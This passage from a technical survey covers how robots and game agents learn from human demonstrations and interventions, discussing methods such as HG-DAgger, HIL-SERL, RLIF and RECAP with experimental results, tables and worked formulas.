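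In the cliff walk, when k safe presses remain, the agent has already learned all but the first. It guesses that button wrongly once on average, which uses one step, and then takes k steps to the reward. If one success is enough to learn from, learning the whole walk takes the sum of k + 1 for k from 1 to N, or N(N + 3)/2 steps. For N = 20 that is 230 steps, compared with about 2.1 million for random play to reach the reward once. For N = 30 it is 495 instead of two billion. A real learner needs several successes at each stage, which multiplies the total, but the growth is still roughly N² instead of 2^N. Salimans and Chen confirmed the quadratic growth in experiments.

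On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scored 74,500, the highest published score at the time, after learning from a single demonstration that scored 71,500. Training used no imitation loss, so the agent could depart from the recording. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature its teachers had not known about. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames, which was too much computation to repeat the run and see how reliable the method was.

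The policy was also fragile. When the game repeated the previous action with a probability of 0.25 at every frame, the average score fell to about 10,000. The same method failed on *Gravitar* and *Pitfall!*. It also depends on restoring the game to an exact saved state, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible in the physical world. (Language models are an exception, since a model can begin from any part of a written solution.)

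Starting episodes from demonstrated states can also lower the success rate. Nair and colleagues began some of their block-stacking episodes at random points in the demonstrations. When only the finished tower earned a reward, this raised success at stacking four blocks from 1 to 54 per cent, but lowered success at three blocks from 99 to 89 per cent. An agent that often starts near the goal gets less practice at the beginning of the task and learns to overestimate its reward. The restarts are therefore worth using when the agent gets stuck partway through a task.

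### Letting an imitator play the opening

A robot cannot jump to a saved state, but another policy can take it to a similar one. In Uchendu and colleagues' method, a fixed guide policy, such as one cloned from demonstrations, controls the first h steps of each episode, and a second policy, which learns by RL, controls the rest. At first, h covers nearly the whole task. Whenever the two policies together reach a set level of performance, h decreases, until the second policy controls the whole episode.

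The guide does not have to be good at the task. Uchendu and colleagues proved that, with simple random exploration, a guide can reduce the practice needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the task. The main condition is that the guide visits the states a good policy would visit, even if it chooses the wrong actions there. Their tests on simulated grasping agree with this. With 20 demonstrations, a clone picked up a specified object in only 5 per cent of attempts, but a learner using that clone as a guide reached 54 per cent. The same RL algorithm with the demonstrations in its buffer reached 29 per cent. On the easier task of picking up any object, the clone reached 19 per cent, the guided learner 91 per cent and the learner with demonstrations in its buffer 0 per cent. With 20,000 demonstrations, the gap between the clone and the guided learner on the easier task shrank to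 92 against 95 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how to time the hand-over. Each time h gets shorter, the learner faces starting states it has not seen. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this can make it lose what it has learned, and proposes gradually shortening a randomly chosen hand-over time instead. When Uchendu and colleagues chose h at random in every episode, learning was slower at first but ended at about the same level as with the gradual schedule. Salimans and Chen, by contrast, found it vital to move the starting point backward gradually. Their game lasted about 15 minutes, so the order may matter more in long tasks.

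A poor guide can be worse than none. If it stands still at the start of a maze, the learner gets almost no time to explore until the schedule shortens the guide's turn.

### Mastering the game without human players

Later agents mastered *Montezuma's Revenge* without any human demonstrations, so people may not have been needed. The first was Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) describe in *First return, then explore*. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, groups similar screens together, and stores the best route to each group. It repeatedly picks a group, restores the game to that point, and tries random actions from there. Restoring the game helps because ordinary agents often fail to get back to a promising place when they keep exploring on the way.

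Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, even with random repeats of the player's actions. With hand-picked information about the character's room, position and keys, it averaged 1,731,645, higher than the human world record of 1.2 million. A version that returns to each situation by playing instead of restoring it scored 97,728 with similar information.

Demonstrations still contributed to the scores of 43,791 and 1,731,645, but they came from the search instead of a human player. After the search in both cases, Ecoffet and colleagues trained the final policy with a modified version of Salimans and Chen's backward method, using routes the search had found as demonstrations. The version that scored 97,728 did not need this separate step, because it trained its policy during the search, partly by imitating its own successful attempts.

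Agent57 is a stronger objection because it used no demonstrations. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) combined rewards for novelty with a mechanism that chooses how much to explore during training. The agent was the first to pass the standard human score on all 57 games of the Atari benchmark, and it scored 9,352 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. However, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), it needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score on every game, while the newer agent in that paper needed 390 million. At 60 frames a second, that is about 41 years of play per game for Agent57 and 75 days for the newer agent.

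The Atari scores show that human demonstrations are useful but no longer necessary in a game that a computer can return to a saved state at will or play for months. A physical robot can do neither, because each attempt takes real time, wears out parts and may break something. The case for human demonstrations therefore rests mostly on tasks where practice is limited.

### Learning on a real robot from one demonstration

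*SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, uses RLPD's half-and-half sampling. Its successor HIL-SERL adds a person who takes over when the robot gets into trouble. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced most of that person's work with rules based on one recording. Their system, AutoSERL, works as follows:

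1. A person records one demonstration and marks two points on it, a safe place to retreat to and a place where the robot is in stable contact with the target.
2. During practice, the program compares the gripper's position with a section of the recording that moves forward over time. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the nearest point in that section, and that point lies ahead, the program steers it back to within 5 mm.
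3. If the gripper makes almost no progress for 20 steps between the two marked points, the program takes it to the safe place and replays the recording from there to the point of contact.
4. After an attempt that succeeds with fewer than ten corrections, the program switches all corrections off, and the robot practises alone.

The demonstration buffer holds the recording and the automatic corrections. Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks and switched off all corrections for the final trials. It succeeded in all 50 trials on every task after the training times below. SERL and HIL-SERL each had 20 demonstrations, and SERL had the same training time as AutoSERL. Cloning had between 1 and 20 demonstrations, depending on the task.

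| Task | AutoSERL training (minutes) | SERL successes | Cloning successes | HIL-SERL training to reach 50 of 50 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 6 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 8 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 0 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 48 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 6 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 60 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 70 |
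| Open a drawer | 45 | 0 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 45 |

The robot improved on the recording. In the power-plug task, a deliberately imperfect demonstration took 99 steps, and the trained policy took 54. Switching off the corrections was important for this kind of improvement. In the drawer task, when the program kept correcting the robot throughout training, success peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined.

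Besides recording the one demonstration, a person marked the recovery points, set the thresholds and labelled attempts as successes or failures by hand. The tests in the table always started from the same position, with the target about 10 to 20 cm away. In a separate test, the power plug's starting position varied by up to 3 cm in each direction, and AutoSERL still learned more reliably than SERL. The main weakness is recovery, because a single recording shows one way to approach the object and only a few of the ways an attempt can go wrong. When a task can fail in many ways, replaying part of that recording may not let the robot recover, and someone may still have to step in.

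## Letting a person take over during training

When a person takes over during training, their correction (also called an intervention) shows the policy how to recover, and its timing suggests where the policy went wrong. Early methods used only the recovery, while several later ones also use the timing.

### HG-DAgger: copying the recovery

In one version of DAgger, a weighted coin toss at every step decides whether the system carries out the person's action or the policy's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this spoils the person's labels. Drivers steer by watching how the car responds. If the car ignores some of their movements, the steering seems to lag, and they may overcorrect or change how they drive. If the policy makes every decision, the car doesn't respond to their steering at all.

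In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes full control, steers back to a safe position and returns control to the policy. The system stores only the person's actions during these recoveries, adds them to the earlier data and retrains the policy by supervised learning.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled steps, then received about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the coin toss gave the policy more control, possibly because of the apparent lag. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never left the road or hit anything. The DAgger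 policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The road test covered only five obstacle layouts, too few to rank the methods firmly.

The method works only if the person can spot danger and react in time. Like other imitation methods, it cannot make the policy better or faster than the person. It also learns nothing from the actions that made the takeover necessary, because the system discards them.

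### HIL-SERL: practising with a person on hand

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, kept HG-DAgger's way of taking over but trained the policy with RL. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

1. An operator steers the robot through the task to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. The system trains a classifier on them to recognise success.
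2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises. It gets a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, and each training batch draws equally from the demonstration buffer and a second buffer of practice, as in RLPD.
4. The operator watches, holding a 3D mouse, and takes over when the robot gets stuck or is heading for a position from which it cannot recover.
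5. The system stores the operator's steps in both buffers, and the policy's own steps only in the practice buffer.
6. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves, until the robot works alone.

Storing corrections twice greatly increases their influence. Suppose the robot has 1,000 demonstrated steps, 2,000 steps of correction and 28,000 steps of its own. A batch of 256 then contains about 94 correction steps. If the corrections were only in the practice buffer, the batch would contain about nine.

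The classifier has to be very reliable, because it replaces the task's reward. Luo and colleagues generally achieved more than 95 per cent accuracy with their classifiers, and collected extra images to remove remaining errors. Small error rates matter because the classifier checks every step. If it wrongly detected success in 1 per cent of images, and the errors were independent, it would reward 63 per cent of failed 100-step attempts. The real figure would be lower, because errors in consecutive images tend to occur together. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that a classifier that looked good before training could still make many mistakes during practice. Their operator corrects these mistakes with a foot pedal, and the system retrains the classifier on the corrected labels.

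### How well it worked

Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on single-arm and two-arm tasks, and it succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. They compared it with imitation policies, most of which were trained using HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections as HIL-SERL.

| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Imitation success (%) | Imitation cycle time (s) | HIL-SERL cycle time (s) |
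|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 | 79 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit a shelf's first side panel | 2 | 77 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Fit its second side panel | 1.75 | 79 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Fit its top panel | 1 | 35 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 | 41 | 20.3 | 8.8 |
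| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79 | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8 | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average | – | 49.7 | 9.6 | 5.4 |

In a further test, the robot had to assemble the whole shelf by running the three panel policies in turn, with up to two attempts at each panel. The HIL-SERL policies completed all ten trials, and the imitation policies completed one.

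The imitation average of 49.7 per cent includes two tasks, Jenga and flipping, whose policies were simply cloned from 50 and 200 demonstrations. The imitation average was 54.2 per cent on the ten tasks that used HG-DAgger for comparison. The same amount of human help therefore produced a much better policy when the robot also learned from its own successes and failures.

The gain in speed comes from the discount factor γ, which makes later successes worth less. RL therefore favours the quicker route, whereas imitation copies the operator's pace. In the memory card task, γ was 0.97 and the robot acted ten times a second, so at the start of an attempt, a success after 4.8 seconds was worth 0.97^48, or 0.23, and one after 8.3 seconds only 0.08.

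Practice also made the policies more reliable. Luo and colleagues mapped where the gripper went during training on the memory-card task. With HIL-SERL, its paths gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, while with HG-DAgger they stayed more spread out. Inside the HIL-SERL funnel, small changes in action greatly changed the estimated return. The robot had learned which movements near the slot led to failure. The HIL-SERL policies also coped with some disturbances. They inserted the card while someone moved the motherboard, and picked up objects again after someone had forced the gripper open.

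The share of time steps under human control fell to zero during HIL-SERL training but did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger. Luo and colleagues obtained these results in a narrow range of conditions. They varied the memory card's starting position by only 4 cm in each horizontal direction and did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings. They were also unsure whether HIL-SERL would extend to much longer tasks.

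### When corrections were necessary

To test how much the corrections helped, Luo and colleagues removed them on three tasks and increased the demonstrations from the usual 20 to 200. They also tried several other methods. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Human input | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Demonstrations and corrections | 100 | 100 | 100 |
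| HIL-SERL without corrections | 200 demonstrations | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| RL alone | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBRL | 200 demonstrations | 75 | 0 | 95 |
| Residual RL | 200 demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| DAPG | 200 demonstrations | 8 | 18 | 72 |
| HG-DAgger | Demonstrations and corrections | 29 | 41 | – |
| Diffusion Policy | 200 demonstrations | 27 | 18 | 56 |
| Behaviour cloning | 200 demonstrations | 12 | 35 | 46 |

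IBRL chooses between the actions of a policy cloned from demonstrations and those of an RL policy. Residual RL learns adjustments to a cloned policy's actions, and DAPG keeps pulling an RL policy towards the demonstrated actions. All three depend heavily on the demonstrations, and they did worst on the two assembly tasks, where cloning was also poor. Diffusion Policy is an imitation method that can represent several ways of doing a task.

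In the memory card and dashboard tasks, ten times as many demonstrations did not make up for the missing corrections. Like Mario stuck against an obstacle, a memory card can get wedged at an angle, and even 200 skilled demonstrations may not show how to free it, whereas a correction can start from that position.

In the flipping task, the robot reached 100 per cent success from demonstrations and practice, without needing corrections. For the Jenga task, Luo and colleagues provided 30 demonstrations but no corrections, which they considered impractical. Both tasks depend on a fast movement that the robot has to get right from the start, so a person has little chance to improve it partway through. For such tasks, it makes sense to try demonstrations and RL before paying someone to watch the robot.

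The experiment did not test corrections without initial demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether those demonstrations were necessary once a person was there to intervene.

### Why a rescue can inflate the value estimates

A takeover that ends in success can teach the wrong lesson about the steps before it. The critic updates its estimate for each action towards this target:

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the policy would take in the next state. Suppose the robot jams a plug against the edge of a socket, and a person takes over and inserts it in 20 steps. With γ = 0.97, the final reward of 1 is worth 0.97^19, or 0.56, at the moment of takeover. If the policy would have succeeded from there one time in ten, at the same speed, the true value of that position is 0.056.

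The critic has little evidence of this, because the person stepped in before the policy could fail. Its data include a success from that position, and a neural network tends to give similar estimates for similar inputs. The critic may therefore assign a value near 0.56 to both the policy's action and the person's. The push that jammed the plug then gets a target of about 0.54, ten times too high, and training makes that push more likely.

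Luo and colleagues warn operators not to keep making long, infrequent takeovers that end in success, because the inflated estimates can make training unstable, especially early on. They used long takeovers at first, when the policy was poor, but shortened them as it improved. The policy learned faster when the operator corrected specific mistakes and otherwise let the robot explore. If the person gets the plug clear of the edge and then hands back control, the policy has to finish the task, so the outcome reflects its own ability.

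Intervening too often is also harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that correcting every minor mistake made the policy depend on help, and they wrote a standard procedure for their operators.

### RLIF: treating a takeover as a penalty

People often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it. A safety driver may brake hard just before a collision, but a policy that copies this will learn to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the danger. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the decision to intervene as the reward. The step that leads to a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0, with no separate reward for completing the task. The agent trains on all the steps with RLPD and learns to avoid being interrupted. A robot that stands still gets the highest possible return if nobody interrupts it, so the operator has to intervene against inactivity too.

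To control the quality of the help, the researchers simulated experts that chose their actions with one policy and decided when to intervene with a separate value function, Q_ref. An expert took over with a probability of about 0.95 whenever

Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, policy's action) + δ

and otherwise with a probability of about 0.05. A smaller δ means that the expert interrupts over smaller mistakes. The table gives scores on a scale where 100 is the score of a very good reference policy.

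| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers timed by Q_ref | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin a pen in a robot hand | About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Spin a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | About 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| One-legged hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

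RLIF far outperformed the weak experts when takeovers were well timed. With random timing, it lost most of this advantage in walking, and less accurate versions of Q_ref produced worse policies. RLIF thus needs less skill from the person than imitation does, but more reliable judgement about when to take over. Its lead also shrinks when the expert is good. In walking with the best expert, a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113, slightly more than RLIF.

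A theoretical result in the same paper makes the difference precise. Let L_exp be the return lost, compared with the best possible policy, by acting as the expert does. Let L_ref be the loss of the policy that the expert uses as a standard for judging the robot. The losses of the trained policies then satisfy these limits:

RLIF: loss ≤ min(L_ref, L_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger: loss ≤ L_exp + δε/(1 − γ)

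Here ε measures how often the trained policy's actions differ from those of the expert or the standard. Suppose an expert acts clumsily and loses 85 points, but judges the robot by a standard that loses only 5. The first term is then 5 for RLIF and 85 for DAgger. The result assumes that the expert would have no reason to intervene if the robot followed either the expert's policy or the standard.

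Real operators can also intervene at useful times. With a person intervening, a robot learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and then succeeded in every trial. It also learned to unfold a cloth, a task whose reward would be very hard to program, with 95 per cent success.

### Copying people only where they are consistent

A method that never copies the person's actions wastes the good ones. Zhao and colleagues examined 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging a decorative knot on a hook. Operators made almost the same movement each time they picked up the knot, but their movements varied widely near the hook, where the task demanded precision. The researchers' method, SiLRI, treats this variation as a sign that the actions are unreliable. It fits a model to the demonstrations and corrections, which predicts an average human action β(s) for each state and the spread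 σ(s) around it. The policy then has to stay within a limit:

‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κσ(s)

The constant κ sets how strict the limit is. Where people agree, σ is small and the policy must act much as they do. Where they vary, it has more freedom to follow the critic. A separate network learns a weight λ(s), which rises where the policy breaks the limit and falls where it doesn't. Training minimises

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

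With λ = 3, imitation gets three quarters of the weight and the critic's estimate gets one quarter. With λ = 0, only the critic's estimate counts. However, consistency is an imperfect guide because people can share a bad habit. For example, the pause at the start of Cowling's demonstrations was consistent but harmful.

Across eight tasks on two types of robot arm, SiLRI reached 90 per cent success 18 minutes sooner than HIL-SERL, in at most half the time. On the knot task, SiLRI succeeded in all 15 trials without help, HG-DAgger in about half and HIL-SERL in none. HG-DAgger's success rate on this task had dropped to 40 per cent during training as more poor corrections were added to its data.

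The researchers also used a bin-closing task to test the method with parts removed. Without imitation, training took about 13 minutes longer to reach a similar result. With a fixed imitation weight of 0.5, the policy improved quickly but got worse later, when more flawed corrections arrived.

In another test, a skilled and an unskilled operator each trained a policy to push a T-shaped block. When doing the task themselves, the skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. SiLRI stayed at around 74 per cent success late in training. HG-DAgger averaged 63 per cent, and its success depended more on which operator was helping. There was only one run per operator, so this is weak evidence about the effect of operator skill in general.

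Zhao and colleagues found that HG-DAgger did better than any of the RL methods in the first ten minutes, contrary to the HIL-SERL results. They attribute this to their larger workspace, where objects could move by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work. RL had much more to explore, so imitation was a faster way to start. HIL-SERL's large advantage over imitation may therefore depend partly on keeping the robot close to its target.

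### Giving less credit to the steps before a takeover

Several methods published in 2026 deal directly with the undeserved credit that a rescue creates. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, the method, PACT, first looks for the steps that went wrong. It trains a small network on the demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. If this estimate drops before a takeover, PACT marks the stretch from the drop until progress resumes or the person steps in. It then compares the critic's values for the person's action and the policy's action at the takeover:

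A = max(Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, person's action), 0)

The person has just rejected the policy's action, so a positive A means that the critic ranks the two actions wrongly. PACT subtracts A from the target of the last marked step and progressively less from the targets of earlier ones. If the critic values the policy's action at 0.5 and the person's at 0.4, the last target falls by 0.1. If the critic overrates both actions equally, A is zero and the targets stay too high. PACT also trains the policy directly, moving it towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

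On five tasks, PACT's average success rate was 82.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL. The share of steps under human control fell from 47.1 per cent with HIL-SERL to 32.3 per cent with PACT, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. The largest gain in success was on an assembly task, where the rate rose from 10 to 62.5 per cent. HIL-SERL's average was far below the 100 per cent its developers reported, so its success evidently depends heavily on the tasks and training conditions.

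*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It penalizes the three steps before a takeover by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, with the largest penalty on the step just before it. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so that the penalties cannot outweigh the reward of 10 for success. Sirius, an earlier imitation system, instead ignores a fixed number of steps before each takeover when it trains the policy. Res-HIL also begins with a cloned policy, which it leaves unchanged, and trains a second network to add small adjustments to the clone's actions. This network adds nothing at first, then learns both from the reward and by copying the person's corrections.

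The approach helped most on long tasks. On two versions of a task that required routing a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in, Res-HIL succeeded in 88 and 100 per cent of trials, and HIL-SERL in none. Much of this advantage came from the clone, which already succeeded in 46 and 70 per cent of trials. On an easy insertion task, the full method reached 100 per cent success in eight minutes. Without the penalties, it reached 92 per cent after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. When it did not copy the corrections, it reached only 20 per cent, so the person's actions contributed more than the timing of the corrections.

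A method can also copy the person less as the policy catches up. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each takeover as a judgement that the person's action was better than the policy's. How strongly it moves the policy towards the person's action depends on how much better the critic still rates that action. On three robot tasks, it learned faster and needed less intervention than earlier methods.

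Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, found that copying sparse corrections on their own could sharply lower a robot's success rate. They trained a robot with a wheeled base and an arm on three household tasks. Its original policy succeeded in 39.2 per cent of trials on average. Retraining it with HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, reduced this to 6.7 per cent, which they attribute to overfitting to a small number of corrections. Their own method reached 75.0 per cent. It trains the critic to rate the person's actions above the policy's, instead of training the policy to copy those actions directly.

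The new use of corrections accounts for only part of that improvement. On the two tasks where Gong and colleagues added the components one at a time, the original policy's average success rate was 47.5 per cent. Learning separate adjustments for the base and the arm, with the arm's adjustment taking the base's into account, raised it to 85.0 per cent. Training the critic to prefer the person's actions then raised it to 92.5 per cent.

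## Improving large pretrained robot models by coaching and practice

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task. Developers can instead start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They usually build a VLA by taking a network already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on demonstrations of many tasks.

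After some demonstrations of a new task, a VLA often succeeds part of the time, but improving it further through practice is hard. RL for large policies usually uses policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more probable. These methods must calculate how probable each action was under the policy. Many VLAs produce their movements by flow matching, which refines random numbers step by step into a short sequence of movements, and the probability of a particular sequence is hard to calculate. Policy-gradient methods also work best on fresh attempts by the current policy, and physical robots cannot produce a new batch of attempts after every few updates.

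Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *π\*0.6* by turning RL into a kind of supervised learning. Their method, RECAP, trains a VLA to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, each labeled by whether it was better than a set standard. When the robot works, the model always receives the label for good actions. Their company, Physical Intelligence, explains that without such labels, a policy that copied its own attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes.

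### How RECAP works

1. Train a value function and then a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task.
3. Let the robot attempt the task, and have a person label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert provides corrections, as in HG-DAgger.
4. Train the value function on all the data for this task, so that it predicts how many steps remain until success.
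5. Estimate the advantage of each action. Label the action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative if it does not, but label every human correction positive.
6. Train the policy on all the data, with the label as an extra piece of text in its input.
7. Repeat from step 3 with the new policy.

Steps 4 and 6 start from the pretrained networks each time, because continuing from the previous round's networks could let errors build up. The reward at each step is:

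- 0 if the attempt ends there in success
- −C if it ends there in failure, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

The −1 is the same whatever the robot does, so each attempt still gives only one label about success. In an attempt that will succeed, the return from any point is minus the number of steps left. Amin and colleagues divide this return by the maximum length of an attempt, so that values for both long and short tasks lie between −1 and 0.

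They then calculate the advantage over 50 steps, or one second of movement:

A = sum of the 50 rewards + V(state afterwards) − V(state before)

Suppose an attempt can last at most 1,000 steps. A value of −0.60 means that the robot is about 600 steps from success, and the penalty for taking 50 steps is 50/1,000, or 0.05. If the value after those 50 steps is −0.50, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.50 + 0.60 = +0.05, because the robot has made two seconds' worth of progress in one second. If it had fumbled and the value had risen only to −0.58, the advantage would be −0.03.

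An advantage of +0.05 is labelled positive only if it exceeds the threshold. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's latest attempts counted as positive. The robot already folded T-shirts and shorts reliably but slowly, so for that task they counted only about 10 per cent as positive, which favours the fastest movements.

A small example shows how the labels change behaviour. Suppose that in one situation the recorded robot grasped a shirt by the hem 80 per cent of the time and by the collar 20 per cent of the time. A quarter of the hem grasps and all of the collar grasps have positive labels. Half of the positive examples are then collar grasps, so a policy that receives the positive label will choose the collar 50 per cent of the time instead of 20. The general rule is

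new policy(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × [π(a | s, positive) / π(a | s)]^β

With β = 1, this gives the 50 per cent calculated above, and β = 2 would raise it to 80 per cent. Training leaves out the label 30 per cent of the time, so the policy also learns to act without one, which makes it possible to use a β above 1. Amin and colleagues mostly used β = 1, since high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

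### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two-armed robots. They measured the success rate and the throughput, the number of successes per hour, which also reflects speed. The table shows how much practice each task received.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50 per cent |
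| Fold varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | About 1,000 | None or 658 (see below) | 97 per cent success |

On varied laundry and espresso, practice also roughly halved the failure rate compared with a policy fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Success was about 90 per cent or higher on every task except varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt, one of the hardest items to fold. Box assembly got slower after the first round but improved greatly after the second, so one round may be too few to judge the method on a long task. The espresso policy ran for 13 hours straight.

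Amin and colleagues used the same data to train policies with two other methods for the T-shirt and shorts task. One was a version of PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, with an approximation in place of the missing probabilities. The other, advantage-weighted regression, imitates actions with high advantage and gives little weight to the rest. Both methods had difficulty improving on the policy trained only on demonstrations, and RECAP had by far the highest throughput.

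### How much the corrections helped

None of these experiments isolates the value of corrections, because no two policies differed only in whether they had received them. In the espresso task, about half of the practice attempts included corrections, but the improvement could have come from the corrections, the extra practice or both. Folding T-shirts and shorts is the clearest case of improvement without corrections, but the policy's success rate was already close to the maximum, so the test mainly shows that practice alone can make a competent policy faster.

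The collar test looks like stronger evidence, since the main text of the paper describes it as learning entirely by RL, with 600 attempts in each of two rounds and no corrections. But the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 correction episodes for the same test. Amin and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the 97 per cent cannot show that corrections were unnecessary. (The appendix also describes the 600 box attempts per round as demonstrations, while the main text calls them autonomous.)

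The researchers think corrections are good for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it would not find by itself. They do not expect corrections to improve finer qualities such as speed, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts' interventions vary in quality. On T-shirts and shorts, corrections became hard to provide once the robot worked almost as fast as the expert. Further improvement then has to come from practice, which still needs people to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

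### Whether every correction deserves a positive label

RECAP labels corrections as positive without checking them against the value function. If an operator hesitates or takes a clumsy route, the policy learns to do the same when given the positive label. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this rule assumes experts always give good corrections.

*Q-OIL* (2026) provides evidence against that assumption. It compared people's actions with those of an expert policy in the same states. People fell further short of the expert during takeovers than in demonstrations, and takeovers did not consistently bring the robot into a better position. Across about 40,000 steps of takeover, the actions of the robot's own policy at the end of training were rated at least as highly as the human ones. The paper therefore recommends using corrections to guide exploration, without treating them as the right answers.

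Early in training, a positive label may be right for a correction that falls short of an expert's action, because the correction can still be much better than what the robot was about to do. Once the policy performs better than the operator, the same correction becomes a poor example. RECAP still keeps its label positive in every later round, although it recalculates the labels of the robot's own actions.

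Operators often hesitate or move abruptly at the start of a correction, so an easy precaution is to discard that part. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) did this when training a policy to imitate corrections from many robots. It also ignored the examples in each batch that the policy fitted worst, though it notes that a poor fit does not prove that the person was wrong. Neither step removes a smooth but mistaken correction. The operators in that study differed in skill, with individual success rates ranging from 25 to 95 per cent when they packed a phone into its box by remote control.

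### Learning from a fleet of robots

Several robots can practise at once and pool their experience in a single policy. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, some three to five minutes long, and trained one policy for all the tasks on the robots' own attempts and human corrections. The policy reached an average success rate of 95 per cent, with the largest gains on the long tasks.

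An operator can watch only so many robots, however. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a method for up to 96 robots that uses corrections only at the beginning. The researchers first trained a VLA on demonstrations and then on corrections with HG-DAgger. After that, the robots practised without corrections, using a method called FERT:

1. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
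2. Successful attempts go into a shared store, and the policy learns by imitating them.
3. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end.
4. It finds the ten successful attempts with the most similar stretches and trains on those stretches more often.

A failure therefore determines what the policy practises, but the policy never copies the failed actions. The researchers compared FERT with one round of RECAP, starting both from the same HG-DAgger policy. They ran 120 trials of each policy on two robots not used in training. The table gives success rates in per cent.

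| Task | Demonstrations only | After corrections | RECAP | FERT | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 35.8 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Fold a T-shirt | 65.0 | 85.8 | 91.7 | 98.3 | 82.5 |
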